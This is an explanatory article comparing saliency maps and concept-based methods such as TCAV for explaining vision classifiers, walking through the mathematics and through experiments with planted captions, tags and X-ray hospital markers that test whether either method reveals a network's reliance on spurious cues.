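# Do concept-based or feature-based explanations match where vision models attend?

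## Two meanings of "where a model attends", and two kinds of explanation

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in an image's pixels and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "taxi". It predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until the predictions match the labels on a large set of example images. Reading the weights reveals almost nothing about why the network classified a particular photograph as a zebra, so researchers have built explanation methods. Saliency maps, also called feature attributions, score each pixel or region by its importance to a class score and are usually shown as heatmaps. Concept-based methods score properties or objects that people can name, such as "striped" or "beak".

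In practice, a classifier can get the right answers for bad reasons, and a useful explanation would expose those reasons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe a well-known example from Ribeiro and colleagues in which a network separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

The phrase "where a model attends" has two meanings, which don't always match. It can refer to attention weights, which are numbers that a transformer, one type of neural network, computes while making its prediction. It can also refer to reliance, which means that changing some part or property of the image changes the output. Anyone with access to the network can read attention weights from a single run, but measuring reliance takes at least two runs, one on the original image and one on an altered copy.

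### From pixels to class scores

The basic operation in a convolutional network is a small weighted sum. A filter of 3 × 3 pixels and three colour channels holds 27 weights. The network lays it over one spot of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, write this as

$$a = \sum I^a \odot K,$$

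where $K$ is the filter and $I^a$ is the piece of image under it. Sliding the filter across the picture gives a grid of such sums. A rectifier (ReLU) then sets the negative ones to zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the result. The numbers that a layer produces are its activations. Units in later layers depend on larger and larger pieces of the image, while the grid itself shrinks, often to 7 × 7 cells at the end. In a standard design such as ResNet-50 the network averages each final grid over its cells, and each class score is a weighted sum of those averages.

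*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a vision transformer that instead cuts the image into square patches, for instance 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels for a 224 × 224 image. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. One extra token, the class token, starts out the same for every image. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and the class scores come from the final state of the class token. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes the tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's existing vector.

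The attention step goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. From every token $i$ the layer computes three vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and turns the results into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

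The first expression is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and each row sum to one. Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the comparisons from growing so large that training stalls. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$'s value in what token $i$ receives.

A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single image produces 144 matrices of 197 × 197 weights. Getting a single attention map for an image therefore requires choosing a layer and a head, or a rule for combining them.

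### Why attention weights are not reliance

Standard convolutional networks have no attention matrices. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks, but could not apply the attention-based methods to its one convolutional network. Several of the best-known tests of explanation methods used convolutional networks, so in those tests "where the model attends" can only mean what the model relies on. Six of the seven newer transformers that Nishankar and colleagues tested also have no class token, so no single row of attention weights leads to the prediction.

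Even in a plain vision transformer, a patch's attention weight can be a poor guide to its effect, because the weight is multiplied by the patch's value vector. Suppose the class token gives one patch a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.1, but the first patch's value vector has length 0.2 and the second's has length 5. The first patch then contributes a vector of length 0.12, and the second a vector of length 0.5. Either contribution may also have little effect after later layers, since the class score responds to some directions in the activations and barely to others.

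Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers, because every token after the first layer is a blend of many patches. A high weight on the top-left token in layer ten is therefore not a high weight on the top-left pixels. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that attention weights grow more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular inputs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had measured something similar in images, where most heads in the second half of their network spread their weights widely. Attention maps in vision have an additional artefact of their own. According to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), a few outlier tokens dominate the maps of several modern vision transformers and obscure the meaningful regions. That paper estimates influence by discarding tokens and measuring the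 effect, and treats attention maps as qualitative pictures at best.

Attention weights still have some value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind saliency methods, summarises the dispute over them, which began with language models. Critics found that quite different attention weights can yield nearly the same prediction, so the prediction does not determine the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention may still be one plausible account among several. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) also describes the debate as ongoing. It seems sensible to treat an attention map as a hypothesis about what the model relies on, one that still has to be tested.

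The original vision transformer paper shows how easy it is to skip that step. Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that their model "attends to image regions that are semantically relevant for classification". Their evidence was a set of example maps made with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers. The maps show large weights on the objects, but they don't show whether the class score would fall without those regions.

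### Three things called "feature"

In writing on saliency maps, a "feature" is an input feature, meaning a pixel, patch or region of the input. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state which unit they use, because scores over pixels and scores over larger regions are not directly comparable.

In research on the internals of neural networks, a "feature", or learned feature, is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to some pattern. To find the pattern, researchers adjust an image until one unit responds as strongly as possible. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, the resulting images typically show colours and repeating textures for early layers and recognisable things such as a cup or a goose for later layers, but for many units they show nothing a person can interpret. Methods such as sparse autoencoders search the activations for learned features without starting from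 a list of names.

Finally, some authors use "feature" for a simple visual property, such as colour, as opposed to an object category. So a claim that a network's attention is "feature-based" could mean three different things. A category-level explanation uses named concepts or object classes, while a feature-level explanation can involve any of the three kinds of feature.

### Saliency methods

The simplest saliency map is the gradient. For class score $f_c$ and image $x$, each pixel value $x_i$ gets the score

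$$S_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

which measures how fast the class score moves when that value moves by a tiny amount. For a colour image, the usual practice is to keep the largest of the three channel scores. Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled, because the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart. SmoothGrad deals with this by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the resulting gradients.

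A harder problem is saturation. Once the network has plenty of evidence for a class, small changes stop mattering, and the gradient drops towards zero on the very pixels that supplied the evidence. Sarpong and Commey give a one-variable example. Take $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Going from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, yet the gradient at 1 is only about 0.034. Integrated Gradients repairs this by adding up gradients along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, to the actual image:

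$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores then sum exactly to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, but they depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets a score of zero however much it matters, so the method fails on the body of a black animal. The problem is not limited to black pixels. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to $x_2$. Both results are correct, because each explains the change in $f$ from a different baseline.

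Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient passes back through each rectifier. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient wherever the unit was inactive, and the guided version also discards negative gradients. The resulting maps show clean outlines of objects, but they cannot show evidence against a class, and Mucsányi and colleagues see no justification for why the rule should work.

Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one. It averages the gradient of the class score over each activation grid $A^k$ to get one weight $\alpha_k$ per grid, computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$, and stretches the result to the size of the image, so a 7 × 7 grid gives a blurry map. On a transformer, users must first rearrange the patch tokens into a grid.

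Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. Attention layers need their own rules. Nishankar and colleagues could apply a transformer version only to the plain vision transformer, because the published rules did not cover the attention variants in the other six.

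These methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues, whom Sarpong and Commey cite, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Wang and colleagues point to a reason that no refinement will remove. A saliency map must assign thousands of scores to account for one output, and infinitely many sets of scores would do so.

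### Concept probes and concept bottlenecks

A linear concept probe asks whether a layer's activations carry information about a named concept. To build one for "striped", a researcher collects images with and without stripes, runs them all through the trained network without changing it, and records the activations $h$ at one layer. The researcher then fits a simple classifier on those recordings,

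$$\hat{c} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe sorts new images correctly, the layer encodes stripes in a form that a single weighted sum can read. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a close relative of this procedure, a linear fit from frozen activations to class labels, as a cheap measure of how good their networks' representations were. The vector $w$ also picks out a direction in the layer's activations that separates striped images from the rest, which researchers call a concept activation vector.

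A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A dog classifier might encode grass in its middle layers and never use it in later layers, and a probe for "grass" would still succeed. Testing whether the network uses the information takes an extra step, such as TCAV, which measures how the class score responds to a small move along the concept direction.

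Concept bottleneck models are designed to predict a class from concepts. The first part of the network, $g$, maps the image to a list of concept scores, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak". Training it requires images with both concept and class labels. The second part, $h$, predicts the class from those scores alone: $\hat{y} = h(g(x))$. A person can therefore change one concept score, rerun $h$ and see exactly how the prediction changes. But the design doesn't force $g$ to compute the "black wing" score from the wing's pixels. If black wings and black tails always appear together in the training images, a score computed from the tail would fit the labels equally well.

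A concept score is awkward to compare directly with a saliency map, because the score belongs to a named concept with no location and the map shows only unlabeled locations. Both imply something about which changes to the image would change the model's output, and experiments can test those implications.

### Faithful, plausible, and how to tell them apart

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network computes, and plausible to the degree that it matches what a person expects. In the wolf example, a map that highlights the animal is plausible but wrong, while a map that highlights the snow is faithful but looks like an error. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that when a map looks strange, inspection alone cannot tell a bad map from a bad network. A person judges a heatmap from the image and the label, without seeing the network's computation. Researchers therefore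 use several kinds of test, each with its own limitations.

Removing parts of the image is the test closest to the definition of reliance. The tester deletes pixels in the order the map ranks them and checks whether the class score falls faster than under random deletion. The difficulty is choosing what to put in place of the deleted pixels. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce an example in which a ResNet-50 classified a partly blanked-out picture of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of blanks, whether the important or the unimportant regions were removed. A small vision transformer kept its prediction or gave a reasonable one. A fall in the score may therefore come from the damage itself, and this may affect some architectures more than others. Some researchers retrain the network on the altered images so that blanks are no longer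 unusual inputs, but the experiment then tests a new network instead of the one that needed explaining.

Researchers can create a correct answer to check explanations against by planting a known signal in the training images, such as a written caption, and controlling how reliably it predicts the class. If they then confirm that the trained network depends on the signal, an explanation method that misses it has failed. Success is harder to generalise from, because planted signals are usually compact and easy to learn, and a method that finds one may still miss a diffuse cue such as lighting or texture.

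Randomising the network is an easy way to screen out bad maps. The tester replaces the learned weights with random numbers, and a map that hardly changes cannot have been describing what the network learned. Passing the test proves much less, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them. Failures also need careful interpretation, because even an untrained network extracts some useful information from images, so some structure in its maps is legitimate. Mucsányi and colleagues mention that a randomly initialised convolutional network with only a linear layer trained on top reaches about 4% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%.

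Comparing a map with the annotated position of an object measures localisation, but the test can be lenient. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit when its highest pixel falls inside a box around the object. Objects in ImageNet photographs are large and central, and Nishankar and colleagues found that a random point hits the box about 60% of the time. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on one transformer, Swin-B. They also measured the share of each map's total value that lay inside the object's exact outline. On this measure the same Grad-CAM maps scored 0.51, against 0.18 for a random map, and no method on any network exceeded 0.60. The pointing-game rankings of methods also differed between networks, with an average correlation of 0.35. The networks differ in size as well as design, so the cause is uncertain, but a method's good results on convolutional networks are weak evidence that it will work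 well on transformers.

Even with a stricter outline, the localisation score would not measure whether a map matches what the network uses. If a classifier relies on snow outside the outline, the more faithful of two maps will highlight the snow and get the lower score. Annotated positions are evidence about faithfulness only after a separate experiment, such as deleting the annotated part, has shown that the network depends on that part.

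## Captioned photographs: concept scores and saliency maps against a known answer

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) made an early direct comparison between a concept-based method and saliency maps, using written captions as the planted signal. Their dataset had three classes, zebra, cab and cucumber, with a word written into each picture. They trained four networks on versions of the dataset that differed only in noise, meaning how often the word was wrong. With no noise, every picture of a cab carried the word "cab". At 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct one in about 30% of the pictures.

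They then tested each network on photographs without captions. Its accuracy should drop if it had relied on the captions, but not if it had relied on the photographed object. They used this accuracy as an approximate correct answer for checking both kinds of explanation.

### How TCAV turns example images into a score

The paper introduced the concept-based method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user picks a layer $l$ of the trained network and fits a linear concept probe there to separate images that show the concept from random images. In some of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 concept pictures from a search engine were enough.

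The method treats an image's activations at that layer, $f_l(x)$, as one long list of numbers. The concept activation vector (CAV) $v$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary and points to the concept's side. In a convolutional layer, the list has a separate entry for each filter at each grid cell, so the same filter can get a different weight at the top left than at the bottom right. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that CAVs can depend on where the concept appears in the image, and that they are inconsistent across layers.

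The remaining layers of the network, $h_{l,k}$, turn the activations into a score for class $k$. TCAV measures how fast that score changes when the activations move a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon v\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v .$$

By the chain rule, moving the activations by $\epsilon v$, where $v$ is the CAV, changes the class score by $\epsilon$ times the dot product of $v$ and the score's gradient with respect to the activations, plus terms that vanish faster than $\epsilon$. A gradient saliency map also uses derivatives of the class score, but takes them with respect to each pixel instead of along one direction inside the network.

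The TCAV score for the class is the share of its images $X_k$ with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|} .$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and three zebra images have the gradients (0.4, −0.1), (0.1, −0.3) and (0.5, 0). The sensitivities are

- 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.16
- 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.18
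- 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.30

Two of the three are positive, so the score is 2/3. It would still be 2/3 if every gradient were a hundred times smaller, because the score uses only the signs.

A meaningless direction also gets a score. In the example, the direction (1, 0) gives sensitivities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, for a perfect score of 1, and the opposite direction scores 0. When the images of a class have similar gradients, many directions will score near 0 or 1, so a high score from a single CAV is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ on average from 0.5, which they take to mean no relation, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. On the network GoogLeNet, this procedure rejected a high score for "dotted" in the zebra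 class at one layer. Passing the test means that the direction of the effect is consistent, but with 500 runs even a small, steady departure from 0.5 can pass.

### Results of the caption experiment

In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues built one CAV for each object class from pictures of that class, and one for each caption from captioned pictures in which they randomly shuffled the pixels outside the caption.

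All four networks classified cabs well without captions, even the one whose training captions had always been right, and all four had high TCAV scores for the cab images. Cucumbers were more informative because the networks differed. Accuracy on caption-free cucumbers and the TCAV score for the cucumber images both rose with the noise in the training captions. The paper's charts show this agreement, but it rests on only four networks and two classes, and the paper gives no correlation coefficient.

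To test the saliency maps, the researchers recruited 50 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, covering three classes and two saliency methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the image and the caption were to the network on ten-point scales and how confident they were on a five-point scale.

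People using the maps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting each task as one judgement gives 300 judgements and a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points, so the result is compatible with guessing. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference between image and caption or picked the wrong one. For cabs in the noise-free network, they thought the caption mattered more. Whenever one saliency method led people to the right answer, the other did not. People were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to check a network by looking at maps.

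### How even the contest was

Kim and colleagues compared TCAV's scores directly with the accuracy figures, but they tested the saliency maps through human readers. The captions sat at the bottom of the pictures, so a program could have added up each map's values inside the caption area, corrected for the area's size, and checked whether the total rose and fell with the network's reliance on captions. The paper reports no such measurement. The 52% therefore reflects both the maps and their readers, and the maps quite possibly contained information that the readers missed. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of behavioural studies of saliency maps, lists several in which people's ability to interpret the maps did not match automated measures of the maps' quality.

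Saliency maps are made for people to look at, so it is fair to count a map that people misread as a failure, but concept explanations should then be tested on readers too. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test with 125 people, using weighted lists of concepts rather than TCAV scores. Participants marked which concepts they saw in a picture, then guessed which of four classes the network had predicted. With eight concepts they were right 64.8% of the time, against 60.0% for a group that saw only example images for each class. That gap is small compared with the standard deviation between participants, which was above 20 points in both groups. Longer lists also made concepts harder to recognise, with participants finding 71.7% of the concepts present in a picture when the list had eight entries and 56.8% when it had 32.

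People also saw a narrow range of maps. They came from two saliency methods, both of which score individual pixels from gradients, and only from the networks with 0% and 100% noise. The study did not include Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions and might have made it easier to tell a strip of text from a cab. Still, the poor result for the two methods fits other work from the time, cited by Kim and colleagues, in which maps from randomised networks resembled those from trained ones.

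Finally, the experimenters knew the two candidate cues before they started. TCAV only had to score "cab" and "caption" because someone had already thought of captions and built a CAV for them, and the rating form named both cues for the human readers. The experiment did not cover the case where nobody suspects the caption. A TCAV user would then probably never test for it, whereas a saliency map might at least show a bright strip along the bottom of the picture. Finding unsuspected cues is arguably the main advantage of saliency maps, and this experiment did not measure it.

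The ground truth is also incomplete. Accuracy on caption-free pictures shows whether the object alone is enough for the network, but not which cue the network follows when the object and caption conflict. A network could recognise a cab without a caption and still call it a zebra when the word "zebra" appears below it. Testing for this requires pictures with captions that name the wrong object.

### A rerun with conflicting tags

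De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, set up such a conflict. They kept the same three classes but replaced the captions with tags of random size and position, each a letter in a coloured square: "Z" for zebras, "T" for taxis and "C" for cucumbers. They trained five small convolutional networks on datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures had a tag. The test pictures, 200 per class, all had the wrong tag, with "C" on zebras, "Z" on taxis and "T" on cucumbers.

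Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, which the networks mostly mistook for taxis, as expected if they relied on the "T". TCAV gave sensible scores for the network trained without tags, high for the objects and neutral or negative for the tags. For the four networks trained with tags, it gave high scores to both objects and tags, although the accuracy results showed that their relative importance had changed a great deal.

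This is less favourable than the original result for cucumbers, where the TCAV score rose and fell with the accuracy. The two experiments differ in their networks, their CAVs and the kind of planted cue, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. De Santis and colleagues were also proposing a rival score, but their diagnosis follows from the TCAV formula. If the tag and the object both raise the class score in every picture, both get a TCAV score of 1, even if one raises it fifty times as much as the other.

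The zebra class also shows how a list of named concepts can miss a network's actual rule. The network trained on fully tagged pictures classified anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". An analyst who tested only the "Z" tag and the zebra itself could learn that the tag was unimportant, but not that the network relied on the absence of the other two tags. De Santis and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients maps for this case highlighted the entire image rather than the "Z". That is consistent with the rule, but a reader who did not already know the rule would have struggled to work it out from the maps.

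### Small steps and large changes

Captions and tags are separate objects that an experimenter can add or remove, but texture is harder to isolate. People often recommend concept methods for properties like texture, because a saliency map can mark a striped region without showing whether the stripes or the shape mattered. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) describes this limitation of saliency methods and proposes robust concept activation vectors (RCAV), a variant of TCAV.

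RCAV moves the activations a finite distance along the concept direction and measures how the prediction changes. TCAV uses the slope at the starting point, which can have the opposite sign from that change. Suppose a class score follows $h(t) = t - t^2$ along the concept direction, with the image at $t = 0$. The slope there is 1, so TCAV counts the image as positively influenced, but a step of length 2 changes the score by 2 − 4 = −2. Replacing one texture with another is a large change to an image, so the slope may be the wrong quantity to measure. The same could apply to the captions, since removing a word is not a tiny change either.

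### The images behind the concept

A CAV depends on the images that the user happens to collect. To measure how much, Ramaswamy and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes and built CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two different collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. If a CAV captured how the network represents "ceiling" or "rock", the two versions should point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The average was about 0.08, which is almost perpendicular. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.006 for "bag" and −0.024 for "rock".

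The CAVs separated images with the concept from images without it reasonably well in both collections, so poor classifiers were not the reason. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. A classifier can use whatever else tends to appear with the concept in its own collection.

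Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors rather than the final TCAV scores, but the scores can change too. In the earlier example, replacing the direction (0.6, 0.8) with the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) gives sensitivities of 0.38, 0.26 and 0.40 on the same three zebra images, so the score rises from 2/3 to 1 although the network is the same. With a simpler method that explains a class by a weighted list of concepts, the explanations themselves changed. The method explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and by plaything and road with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing images that resemble the network's training data, and acknowledge that few suitable labelled collections exist.

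The TCAV score also depends on the random images used for contrast. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) calls the choice of these images "rather arbitrary" and warns that it may affect the score strongly. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) finds that when the random images are redrawn, the variance of the CAV falls roughly as $1/N$ with their number $N$, but the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling because some of the images being scored have a sensitivity close to zero. If the example included a fourth zebra with the gradient (0.4, −0.3), its sensitivity to the CAV (0.6, 0.8) would be exactly 0. A new draw of random images that turned the CAV slightly to (0.61, 0.79) would make the sensitivity 0.007 and the score 3/4, while a turn the other way, to (0.59, 0.81), would make them −0.007 and 2/4.

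Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores from many runs, each with a modest number of random images. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue for training one CAV on all the images instead. They replace each yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(S/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $S$ is the image's estimated sensitivity and $\tau$ is the uncertainty in that estimate. With $\tau$ = 0.05, the borderline zebra counts as 0.56 or 0.44 instead of 1 or 0, and the score moves only between about 0.64 and 0.61. This makes the score more stable, but it does not answer the objection of De Santis and colleagues. In this form each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, so a tiny positive effect still counts as almost a full vote once the estimate is precise enough.

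Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show how these problems could mislead someone checking a medical classifier. They trained a network to classify skin lesions using photographs that never showed the edge of a microscope lens. They then pasted lenses into some of the melanoma pictures in a separate test set and used several methods to measure how important the lens was to the network. Across nine versions of the test set, the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. TCAV's importance for the lens stayed high throughout and fluctuated without following the correlation. In a related test with a pasted timestamp, which no network had seen in training, the timestamp's share of TCAV importance ranged from 0.5% to 11% across test sets.

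Rane and colleagues treat zero as the right answer in both tests, reasoning that a network cannot learn to rely on something absent from its training. That is open to question, because an unfamiliar object can still change a network's output, and the definition of reliance does not require the network to have seen the object. The swings are harder to defend, because every audit used the same network and changed only the test images.

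## Hospital tags planted in X-rays: can either method reveal reliance on them?

The designers of the caption experiment knew about the cue, but in practice the cue may be one that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, studied that harder situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They describe an engineer who receives a trained network that grades knee arthritis from X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. They asked whether she could discover this from explanations.

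The researchers planted signals in three sets of images: hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The signals were a small hospital tag ("MGH"), a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In training, each signal appeared in only one class; the tag, for example, was only on the hands of pre-pubertal children. The researchers used either a small convolutional network with six layers or a ResNet-50, and trained five networks for each condition from different random starting weights.

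### Checking that a network relies on the signal

Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. To check, Adebayo and colleagues took images without the signal that the network placed in some other class, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They call this share the spurious score:

$$SC_{c,j} = P\big(f(x_{+c}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

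where $f(x)$ is the predicted class of image $x$, $x_{+c}$ is the same image with signal $c$ added, and $j$ is the class that the signal accompanied in training. Suppose a network places 200 untagged hands outside the pre-puberty class. If adding the tag moves 180 of them into that class, the score is 0.90, and if it moves 12, the score is 0.06.

The researchers called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The score measures reliance directly and sets the signal against the rest of the picture, which Kim and colleagues' accuracy test did not do. But a network that scores 0.5 belongs to neither group, so the results apply only to networks that follow the signal almost every time. A network that used the tag as one cue among several would probably be harder to detect.

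### Saliency maps: hits and false alarms

The team tested four saliency methods, which were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. For a network that relies on the tag, they defined the correct map as one that marks only the tag. They compared maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how closely two images match in brightness, contrast and local patterns. Identical images score 1, and the team's rule of thumb was that 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

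They used three measures:

- **Detection of a known signal.** This compares the spurious network's map of a tagged image with the true tag region. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern.** This compares the maps that the spurious and normal networks produce for images without the tag. It simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks at ordinary images. A high value is bad, because nothing in the maps would strike her as odd.
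- **False alarm.** This takes the normal network's map of a tagged image and compares it with the spurious network's map of that image or, in a variant, with the true tag region. A high value is bad, because the map would make a user suspect a network that ignores the tag.

For the tag on hand X-rays, the average similarities were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
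|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map vs true tag region | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map vs true tag region | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Normal vs spurious network, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal vs spurious network, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four saliency methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but their maps also matched the tag's region, at 0.46 to 0.61, when the network ignored it (second row). This makes the maps much less useful for detecting reliance. The results were worse on the dog photographs, where the gradient map matched the tag region at 0.71 for the spurious networks and 0.76 for the normal ones, so a bright tag on the map was no evidence of reliance. Guided Backpropagation had the best detection scores but also the highest false-alarm scores. Adebayo and colleagues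 point to earlier findings that methods of its kind barely respond to the weights in a network's later layers.

The last row is harder to interpret than the paper's conclusion suggests. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that saliency maps of ordinary images do not reveal an unknown tag, yet three of the four methods had similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule. The two networks' maps did differ, but the tag may not be the reason. Two normal networks with different starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps, and the measure includes no such comparison. The engineer has even less to go on, because she has only one network and no matching normal one to compare it with.

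All four methods failed to reveal the blur even when it was a known signal, with similarities of 0.13 to 0.35 across the three sets of images. Its true region is the whole background, so scattered marks there would give a reader little reason to think of sharpness. *Mask of Truth* describes a similar divide in real chest X-rays, using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the parts of an input. When a network diagnosed an enlarged heart, the SHAP maps highlighted pacemakers, a shortcut that doctors can easily spot and understand. On images with the heart region removed, the maps highlighted the picture's edges for no apparent reason. Noise patterns from particular scanners might not show up in such maps at all.

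### TCAV needs the right concept on its list

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist labelled images for six anatomical concepts that doctors use to judge bone age: three sets of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. Adebayo and colleagues computed TCAV scores for these and for the planted signals, retraining each probe 100 times. TCAV produces scores rather than maps, so they couldn't use structural similarity and turned to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. Its statistic is

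$$D = \max_t \big|F_1(t) - F_2(t)\big|,$$

where $F_1(t)$ is the share of the first set at or below $t$, and $F_2(t)$ is the same for the second set. Suppose 85 of 100 scores from a normal network are at or below 0.6, against 25 of 100 from a spurious network. The gap at that point is 0.60. With 100 scores on each side, a gap above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would conclude that the two networks differ.

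The test detected the difference when the tag or the stripe was among the tested concepts, but it did not detect the blur. TCAV also gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, because normal networks did not get raised scores for the planted signals. The saliency maps highlight a tag whether or not the network uses it.

But when the researchers left out the planted signals and compared only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks for any of the three signals. An engineer who tested only the wrist and finger joints would get the same kind of chart whether or not the network relied on the tag. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, because the test is weak on small samples. With only six scores per network, $D$ would have to reach 5/6 to be significant. Still, the result fits the way TCAV works. It measures each concept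 separately, so there is no obvious reason for a "wrist" score to change when a network also learns to use a tag.

An engineer who suspected that a model relied on the tag would still have to build her probe from X-rays taken at particular hospitals, with their own scanners and patients, and the probe could detect those differences instead of the tag. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

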